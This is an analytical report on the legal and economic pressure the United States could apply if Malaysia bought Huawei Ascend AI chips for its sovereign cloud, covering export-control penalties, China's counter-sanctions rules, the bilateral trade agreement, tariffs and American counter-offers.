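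The recent Huawei cases concern companies that sold to Huawei. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million in sales to Huawei, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (2026). Bosch had shipped miniature sensors and software without the required licence between September 2020 and September 2024 (Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026). It cooperated and became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

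The Bosch case shows that BIS can get money from a large foreign company, but Bosch had good reason to settle because it has a substantial American business to protect. Telekom Malaysia operates mainly in Malaysia and might be more willing to fight or ignore a fine.

### What are the penalties?

The amounts below come mainly from BIS's *Penalties*. BIS normally raises the fixed civil maximum with inflation, but the 2025 figure still applies. A government shutdown prevented publication of the price data needed for the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

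| Measure | Maximum | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation | Conviction for a wilful violation |
| Prison | 20 years per violation | Conviction of an individual for a wilful violation |
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | A violation, which under GP10 includes knowledge |
| Temporary denial order | 180 days, renewable | An imminent or ongoing violation |
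| Denial order after a conviction | 10 years | Conviction for one of several listed crimes |
| Entity List placement | No fixed limit | Reasonable cause to see a risk to US security or foreign policy interests |

Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) requires that a crime be wilful, which makes a criminal case much harder to prove. Prosecutors would generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. A Malaysian executive whose lawyers had advised that the US rule did not apply would have a reasonable defence. For a large purchase, a civil case would also allow a much bigger fine than a criminal one.

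Suppose Telekom Malaysia bought $100 million worth of 910C chips. The maximum civil penalty for that purchase would be $200 million, twice its value, because that is more than the fixed sum of $374,474. The penalty would equal about 40% of the sovereign AI project's budget. BIS could in theory charge the purchase, the transport and the later use as separate violations, which would raise the total.

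The fixed maximum would apply only to a purchase worth less than about $187,000, which is at most nine chips at the $20,000 each implied by Skyvast's 2025 plan. Even a small cluster would therefore come under the value-based maximum.

Actual penalties vary widely. Bosch paid half the value of its sales, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments to SMIC. For a $100 million purchase, the same ratios would mean penalties of $50 million and $200 million. But both companies were sellers, and BIS might treat a buyer differently. The amount also depends on the seriousness of the offence under BIS guidelines.

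The maximum fine may rise. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes Peters, a senior US enforcement official, as saying the current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A Senate bill introduced in June 2026 would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). If the bill applied to the hypothetical purchase, the maximum would be $400 million. The bill was referred to committee, and no further progress has been reported.

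The United States might also struggle to collect a fine. Courts in common-law countries such as Malaysia generally don't enforce another state's penalties, so BIS would need to reach Telekom Malaysia's assets elsewhere or find another way to make it pay. The most effective way would be to restrict the company's access to American technology.

### Why could losing American technology cost more than a fine?

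A company pays a fine once, but a denial order affects every new purchase and repair involving items subject to the EAR. It also bars other businesses from taking part in export transactions with the company involving those items. If Telekom Malaysia were under such an order, a Singaporean reseller of American servers would have to refuse to sell to it, just as an American manufacturer would.

In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from receiving American exports for seven years because it had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted in July, it agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

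Telekom Malaysia would not collapse as quickly as ZTE, because a telecoms operator can keep running the equipment it already has, while ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts for its products. But Telekom Malaysia's existing AI service uses Nvidia chips and would need replacement parts, software updates and more capacity over time. The company could also lose customers that depend on American software or fear being drawn into a dispute with BIS.

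BIS could impose a temporary denial order quickly, because it issues such orders without first hearing from the company. It would still need to show an imminent or ongoing violation. Since GP10 also covers using a chip, BIS could argue that the violation continued for as long as the data centre was running.

The Entity List is more flexible because BIS can choose which items need a licence and how strictly to review applications. It could, for example, restrict Telekom Malaysia's supply of AI chips without affecting its telephone network. The law firm Crowell notes that BIS can list a foreign company for acting against US interests even if it has broken no US law, and compares this threat to a "secondary sanction". BIS could therefore list a buyer of 910Cs without proving how the chips were made.

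A listing can also deter other business partners. In November 2026 Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). It would be awkward for the government if its own sovereign cloud operator ended up on the same list.

BIS could do serious damage to a Malaysian buyer without listing it, by refusing export licences. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a client note from a US law firm, warned in May 2025 that foreign companies using Huawei AI chips might face such refusals. This risk grew for Malaysia in November 2026, when most Malaysian buyers of advanced American chips began to need a licence.

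All these measures would also have drawbacks for the United States. American suppliers would lose a customer, and Malaysians might blame the US government if services got worse. BIS would probably gain more by threatening Telekom Malaysia before it signed a contract than by punishing it after the chips were running.

### Who would be exposed?

Telekom Malaysia would face the greatest legal risk because it would probably order, own and operate the chips. Its best defence would be to challenge BIS's evidence that producing the chips broke US rules.

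**Ministries and officials** could fall under GP10 if they ordered or financed the chips. It is less clear whether a ministry that only ran software on Telekom Malaysia's servers would be "using" the chips, and BIS's guidance doesn't address this. A fine against a ministry would cause a diplomatic dispute and be very hard to collect.

Individual officials are unlikely to face prosecution. They could claim immunity for official acts, and extradition from Malaysia would generally require their conduct to be a crime there too. Travel could be riskier for company executives. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the US's request in 2018, though that case involved alleged bank fraud, not GP10.

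**Banks** would be most exposed if they lent money specifically to buy 910Cs, because they would know what the money was for. Proving that a bank knew about the purchase would be much harder if it had only given Telekom Malaysia a general credit line. Large Malaysian banks also need access to the US dollar system, so they might refuse to finance the project even if they thought BIS's case was weak.

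Integrators, the contractors that assemble and install computer systems, would face more legal risk if they transported or repaired Ascend servers than if they supplied only cables or cooling equipment.

**American companies servicing the system** would be the easiest for the US government to punish, since they have staff and assets in the United States. They include suppliers of storage, networking equipment and business software. Lichtenbaum advises companies to check whether customers may be using advanced Chinese chips and to get confirmation that any such use complies with the EAR. Telekom Malaysia could therefore have to explain its Huawei servers to suppliers that had nothing to do with them.

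### China's threat against companies that comply

A company that obeys BIS could get into trouble with China, which threatened in May 2025 to use its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against anyone who helped carry out the US measures. The law gives the Chinese government broad discretion to penalise companies for following foreign restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

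Article 12 of that law forbids any organisation or individual from implementing discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. It also allows the injured party to sue in a Chinese court, so Huawei could claim damages from a customer that cancelled an order because of the US guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* notes that the law doesn't define what counts as helping to implement a measure. Even a contract clause requiring compliance with US rules might be risky.

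The Chinese authorities have rarely used Article 12. Geopolitechs identified only one public case, in which a European company withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese contractor because the contractor had come under US sanctions. The contractor sued, and the European company eventually obtained a US Treasury licence and paid. That outcome satisfied both governments, but there is no sign that BIS would grant Telekom Malaysia similar permission to use Ascend chips.

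China strengthened its rules in April 2026. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains that under State Council Order 835, the government can identify a foreign measure as unlawful and forbid anyone to implement it. Foreign companies that implement it anyway may be put on a "Malicious Entity List" and face fines, asset freezes or a ban on transactions. Chinese companies and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can apply for a waiver, but a company based in Malaysia apparently can't.

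China first used these powers in May 2026, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). On 2 May the commerce ministry used a 2021 regulation to forbid companies and people in China from complying with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. On 15 May the justice ministry used Order 835 against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Neither action concerned AI chips, but they make the 2025 threat more believable, although Debevoise notes that China has so far used such measures sparingly.

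The risk from China depends largely on when and how a Malaysian buyer rejects Huawei. If Telekom Malaysia chose Nvidia in an open tender for its price or software, Huawei would have trouble proving that the company was carrying out US policy. A buyer that signed with Huawei and then cancelled, citing the BIS guidance, would give Huawei much better evidence. Banks and integrators with business in China would have more to lose than a company whose assets are mostly in Malaysia.

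A buyer that kept its Huawei chips could argue in a US court that Chinese law required it to. US judges have sometimes excused foreign companies for conduct their own governments required, as in a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C makers. Geopolitechs expects this defense to face serious difficulty where the United States invokes national security. The defense would be even weaker for Telekom Malaysia, because it is not a Chinese company and no known Malaysian law requires it to buy from Huawei.

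## What other pressure can the United States put on Malaysia?

The United States could hurt Malaysia most by restricting its supply of AI chips or raising tariffs on its exports. Either could cost Malaysia far more than the 2 billion ringgit sovereign AI project, and neither would require BIS to build a case against a particular buyer, as a fine or denial order would. No US official has publicly threatened to do either over Huawei. The US government gave other reasons for its chip curbs, blacklistings and tariffs in 2026, and it has publicly linked only an offer of help to the project.

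### The November 2026 chip rule

The licence requirement that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within one of those countries. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, though suppliers must report deliveries to them. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips without a licence, but Telekom Malaysia needs one. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

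BIS also restricted remote access to chips. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they have been renting them in Southeast Asian data centres. Anywhere in the world, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. About 333 Nvidia B200s provide that much computing power.

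An operator can't get around the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites, because BIS adds them together. Changing tenants doesn't avoid the limit either. A Malaysian company that bought 1,000 B200s for local customers would need a new licence if it later wanted to rent 400 of them to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

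BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, was the precursor to this control. It confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if that company is outside China. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters had begun to doubt it because the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations and BIS then stopped enforcing most of that rule.

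The May guidance made clear that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a licence. The subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian owner, a possibility BIS addressed in November.

The Commerce Department said the November rule would stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around existing restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. Reuters linked the timing to Trump's meeting with Xi and to pressure on Lutnick over the smuggling of Nvidia chips, but did not mention Huawei's chips or Malaysia's sovereign cloud. BIS filed the rule two days before the White House announced an American consortium for that cloud, but the timing alone doesn't show that officials planned the two together.

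The remote-access control would hardly affect a system that serves Malaysian ministries. The licence requirement for shipments matters more. If Telekom Malaysia chose Nvidia for the project, the US government would have to approve the delivery, and it could attach conditions or take a long time to decide. An American operator would not need that approval, but Anwar wants a sovereign cloud partly because American operators must obey the Cloud Act. It is unclear whether a system built by an American consortium for the Malaysian government would need approval, since that depends on who counts as the final recipient or user of the chips.

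### What the rule could cost Malaysia

Malaysia relies heavily on data centres for investment. It approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That was 35.2% of all approved investment in the country and more than 60 times the budget of the sovereign AI project. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

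Much of that money is safe from the new rule. American companies don't need licences, and data centres that host social media or online shops depend less on advanced AI chips. Operators that planned to rent such chips to Chinese customers are the most exposed. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had not left the market but had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

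A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project was gloomier, saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" and that some operators had reserved half of their electricity for Chinese clients. He is a single unnamed source, and operators have an incentive to reserve more power than they will use, so his figure is best treated as a pessimistic guess.

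Existing data centres also face some legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS used the rule to make "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that thought its old contracts were lawful may now have to worry about them as well as new ones.

The Malaysian government did not challenge the rule. On 18 November trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he was asking US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). He promised to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once he had official details. He also said operators who wanted American GPUs had to follow American rules, which fits Anwar's view that the United States may set conditions on its own companies'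 goods.

BIS could use the licence requirement to put pressure on Malaysia over Huawei without announcing it. Licence applications are confidential, and an official could delay one for months while diplomats discussed Huawei. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, outsiders would probably learn of it only from unnamed sources or from an operator that complained.

### The companies blacklisted in November

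On 24 November the United States added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Two of the seven companies, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, are Malaysian, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Mustaffa counts a third entry under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International. "PT" usually marks an Indonesian company, which may explain why AFP did not call it Malaysian.

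The Malaysian trade ministry responded the same day, saying the national investment agency would advise all data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The ministry added that Malaysia would not let anyone use it "as a channel to circumvent export controls".

That advice went further than an Entity List entry requires, since renting floor space to a listed company does not necessarily supply it with items subject to the EAR. The advice came a few days after the new licence requirement took effect, and Malaysia may have wanted to show the US government that it took smuggling seriously. Malaysia's data centres also had good commercial reasons to avoid the seven companies, since the data centres will need licences themselves.

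No source connects these listings with the Huawei project. The accusation concerned American chips that might reach China, while the sovereign cloud would use Chinese chips in Malaysia. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, yet the Malaysian government signed a cybersecurity agreement with Huawei's local subsidiary in July 2026. Malaysia's quick reaction to the Megaspeed case is therefore poor evidence that it would give up Huawei because of an Entity List entry.

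Within a day of being listed, two small companies, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, faced losing American technology, and officials had advised that local data centres should stop serving them. Telekom Malaysia would be in a much stronger position because the Malaysian government depends on its network. Listing it would also be a far more hostile act, which the US government would presumably save for a serious dispute.

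### What Malaysia promised in the trade agreement

Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It contains commitments that could make a Huawei purchase difficult, but it was almost certainly not in force in early December 2026. The American Presidency Project provides the text as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

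Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". General Prohibition 10 is a unilateral control because the United States adopted it alone, so Malaysia would find it harder to maintain that American rules don't apply to a sale between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one. The US trade representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions only cooperation on export controls, which sounds much less demanding.

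The same article would require Malaysia to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means selling a customer what the United States has refused to sell it. A company that buys Huawei chips isn't doing that. On a broader reading, the US government could argue that the buyer is undermining the controls by giving Huawei revenue and a prominent customer.

Another paragraph of the agreement would have Malaysia cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" between its nationals and the organisations on the Entity List. In US law, Huawei's listing mainly restricts sales to Huawei, but the word "transactions" is broader, so the agreement could also cover purchases from it. However, Malaysia would only have to cooperate towards restrictions in a manner consistent with its own law, and the agreement sets no deadline and does not ban any particular purchase.

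Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricted imports of a product from a third country on economic or national security grounds, it could notify Malaysia. Malaysia would then have to adopt a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable acceptable to both sides. A US import ban on Chinese AI servers could start this process, but the 2025 guidance on Ascend chips could not do so by itself because it is not an import restriction.

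Malaysian ministers read Article 5.1 narrowly. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then trade minister, told parliament that it did not oblige Malaysia to adopt US policies and that the country would act only "if necessary" after discussions, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The text partly supports him because it refers to a "shared" concern, and Malaysia could deny sharing one. But under the article Malaysia "shall" adopt a measure or agree to a timetable, so the government has more room to delay than to refuse.

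Article 6.2 could help either side. It would require state-owned or state-controlled companies to buy on commercial grounds and not discriminate against American goods. If Telekom Malaysia counts as state-controlled and chose Huawei because its chips were cheaper, the choice would seem to meet the commercial test, and the reported description of the decision as "purely commercial" would support Malaysia's case. If the tender had unfairly shut out Nvidia, the US government would have grounds to complain.

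These clauses were controversial in Malaysia. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has separate entries on whether they undermine Malaysia's neutrality, its sovereignty or the role of government-linked companies. According to The Vibes' *Anwar dismisses claims ART jeopardises national interests* (2025), Anwar dismissed such criticism as "purely political" but also said Malaysia could not deny the importance of good relations with the United States.

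### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) shows that Malaysia had not ratified it by late June 2026. On 15 July, Johari said the government would carry out assessments and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

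No later report of ratification has appeared. Under the normal timetable, the governments would have had to exchange their notices by 6 October for the agreement to apply on 5 December, and they would very likely have announced it. Both still refer to the agreement. Astro Awani's *Trump puji kerjasama Anwar, iktiraf perjanjian Malaysia-AS* (2026) reports that on 17 November Trump listed Malaysia among the countries that had signed trade deals with him. Nobody disputes that the agreement was signed, but his statement doesn't confirm that it has entered into force.

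A country that has signed a treaty is normally expected not to defeat its purpose before ratifying it, but one purchase of AI chips would hardly do that. The agreement therefore doesn't prevent Malaysia from buying from Huawei. In published remarks to Bloomberg in September, a State Department spokesperson mentioned the agreement but did not accuse Malaysia of breaking it or cite any of these clauses.

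Ratification would give the United States better arguments but little new power. The agreement has no independent tribunal. A government that believes the other has broken a commitment should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. Both countries can still impose additional tariffs for reasons such as national security or unfair trade, and either can withdraw from the agreement with 180 days' notice.

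Malaysia could gain from cooperating, because under Article 5.2 the United States "may" take its cooperation into account when administering export controls. That offer became more valuable once the November rule took effect. But the word "may" means that Malaysia could give up Huawei and still have no right to faster approvals.

### How high could tariffs go?

Malaysian goods have faced a 10% US tariff since 24 July 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. This tariff concerns forced labour. *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explains that Malaysia received the lower of the available rates because it promised reforms, and could lose that advantage if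 it doesn't carry them out.

The earlier "reciprocal" tariff, which stood at 19% after negotiations in 2025, no longer applies. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for it did not authorise tariffs. The Trump administration has since turned to other laws, including Section 301.

The United States is now proposing a second Section 301 tariff on 14 economies because of excess industrial capacity. The range for Malaysia is 18% to 25%, and talks will continue until the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Johari says that Malaysia has no excess capacity and that the United States is counting materials that Malaysian factories import from countries that do. This explanation is awkward even without a mention of China, and Johari described the US proposal to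 reporters at an event for the Chinese carmaker BYD's Malaysian assembly plant.

The table applies the possible rates to Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, which The Nation Thailand puts at RM200 billion.

| Situation | Total tariff | Annual duty on RM200 billion of exports |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-labour tariff only | 10% | RM20 billion |
| Ceiling that Malaysia claims under the trade agreement | 19% | RM38 billion |
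| With the lowest proposed excess-capacity tariff | 28% | RM56 billion |
| With the highest proposed excess-capacity tariff | 35% | RM70 billion |

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. Some goods may be exempt, American importers initially pay the duty, and a high tariff would reduce the trade it applies to. Still, each percentage point of tariff on RM200 billion of exports comes to RM2 billion a year, equal to the entire budget of the sovereign AI project.

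Johari argues that the trade agreement caps the total tariff at 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). His legal position is weak because Malaysia has not ratified the agreement, and the text allows the United States to impose additional tariffs anyway. He makes a stronger political argument that Malaysia was among the first countries to sign and deserves better treatment than those that didn't.

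The United States could put a separate tariff on semiconductors under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that it considers a threat to national security. In October 2025 Trump was considering rates of up to 300%, and Anwar said after meeting him that the matter was "not an issue" for the time being, according to Bloomberg's *Anwar Says Chip Tariff Not an Issue for Now After Trump Meet* (2025). In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and left open the option of a broader one. Malaysia mostly assembles and tests less advanced chips, so a broader tariff would hurt it much more.

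A 25% tariff on all Malaysian chip exports to the United States would come to about $4 billion a year at 2024 levels, roughly eight times the cost of the sovereign cloud. A 300% tariff would probably stop much of the trade. According to The Vibes' *White House*, the United States said it may take the trade agreement into account in Section 232 decisions. This gives Malaysia a reason to stay on good terms but does not guarantee an exemption.

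Nobody has publicly tied any of these tariffs to Huawei, and doing so would be legally awkward, because buying Chinese AI chips has nothing to do with forced labour and does not create excess factory capacity in Malaysia. But US negotiators can bargain over a range of seven percentage points and don't have to explain every concession. A Malaysian minister could reasonably decide that the months before March 2027 are a bad time to announce a Huawei contract, even if no American had mentioned it.

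Trade between Malaysia and the United States has grown despite existing tariffs. It rose by 39.6% to RM378.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026). That is already more than the RM325 billion for all of 2024. Malaysia can evidently withstand a 10% tariff, but it has more to lose from a higher one as trade grows.

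### Offers of American technology

The United States is also trying to make Huawei's offer less attractive. Trump ordered the creation of an AI export programme in July 2025, and by September 2026 his administration was preparing ready-made packages of hardware and software for the Global South. A government that lacks AI engineers may prefer a working system from one consortium to cheaper chips alone.

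The US consortium announced in November came with an offer of $50 million in financing for Malaysia, but the terms are not public. A grant would be worth the full $50 million, while a loan of that size at two percentage points below the market rate would save Malaysia only about $1 million a year. If Huawei's discounts are as steep as reported, such a loan would save Malaysia far less than they would.

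More money could come from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, or the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad. Under the trade agreement, the United States will work through both to "consider" financing critical sectors in Malaysia, but both can lend there even if the agreement is not ratified. Malaysia may have trouble qualifying for money from the Development Finance Corporation, which has traditionally favoured poorer countries.

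The closest comparison is Egypt, where the US government began assembling its counterbid in direct response to Huawei's bid, according to The Next Web. In Malaysia, the US offer concerns the project for which Huawei's chips were being evaluated. No official has said the offer is meant to keep Huawei out, but that is the most likely reason for the US government to take such an interest in a fairly small foreign cloud project.

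The US government has more to offer and more to withhold in Malaysia than in Egypt because of Malaysia's data centre industry. It also has to satisfy a Malaysian government that wants to keep its data away from US courts. Huawei's Egyptian project was still a bid in September 2026, so it is too early to tell from it whether American counter-offers work.

An offer and a restriction can reinforce each other, as they did with G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations as part of a partnership with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. G42 wanted far more computing power than Huawei could have supplied, and it needed US permission to get it.

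Malaysia's data centre industry is in a similar position, but the sovereign cloud is not, because it may need only a few thousand chips, which Huawei could probably deliver. The US government would gain more leverage if it made licences for the whole industry depend on which chips the Malaysian government chose for its own cloud. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

### What holds the United States back?

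The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment in all sectors, according to Mustaffa. China and Singapore followed with about RM38 billion each. A serious dispute could hurt Microsoft and Oracle, which have data centres in Malaysia, and Nvidia, which sells chips to them and their competitors.

The November rule reduces this problem for chip controls. Because American companies don't need licences, BIS can be strict with Malaysian operators while American-owned data centres keep growing. Nvidia would still lose some sales, but other American companies might gain customers. Tariffs are harder to target because they would also affect goods that American companies make in Malaysia and ship home.

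Malaysia is the world's sixth-largest chip exporter, according to Bloomberg, and handles roughly 13% of global chip packaging and testing. Intel and other American companies have plants in Penang. A chip often crosses several borders before it is finished, so a heavy tariff on Malaysian semiconductors would raise costs for American manufacturers, who could not quickly move the work elsewhere.

The unratified trade agreement gives Malaysia some bargaining power too. Malaysia is supposed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. According to The Vibes, the associated commercial deals include purchases of 30 aircraft, with an option for 30 more, and $150 billion worth of semiconductor and aerospace components. If the United States raised the total tariff to 28% while demanding that Malaysia give up Huawei, members of parliament would have an obvious reason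 to vote against ratification.

David Sacks opposed the Biden-era limits on the grounds that buyers short of American chips would turn to Huawei. His argument seems to apply to the November rule too, because the rule makes Nvidia's deliveries to Telekom Malaysia less certain at a time when Huawei is offering discounts. Huawei could use the revenue from any resulting sales to improve its products.

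That argument is weaker for the Malaysian industry as a whole because Huawei's chip supply is limited. Malaysia has more than half of the data centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, according to the market research firm DC Byte, and Huawei has struggled to make enough chips for customers in China. Most international customers also want Nvidia's software. If BIS refused licences on a large scale, few Malaysian data centres could switch to Ascend, and many would probably stay unbuilt or pass to American owners.

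The argument is more convincing for the sovereign cloud, which is small enough for Huawei to supply, mainly serves the Malaysian government, and is meant to reduce dependence on a foreign state. An American threat to withhold chips would give Malaysian officials another reason to want a supplier that the United States can't cut off, although they would then depend on Huawei, and on China, for repairs and software.
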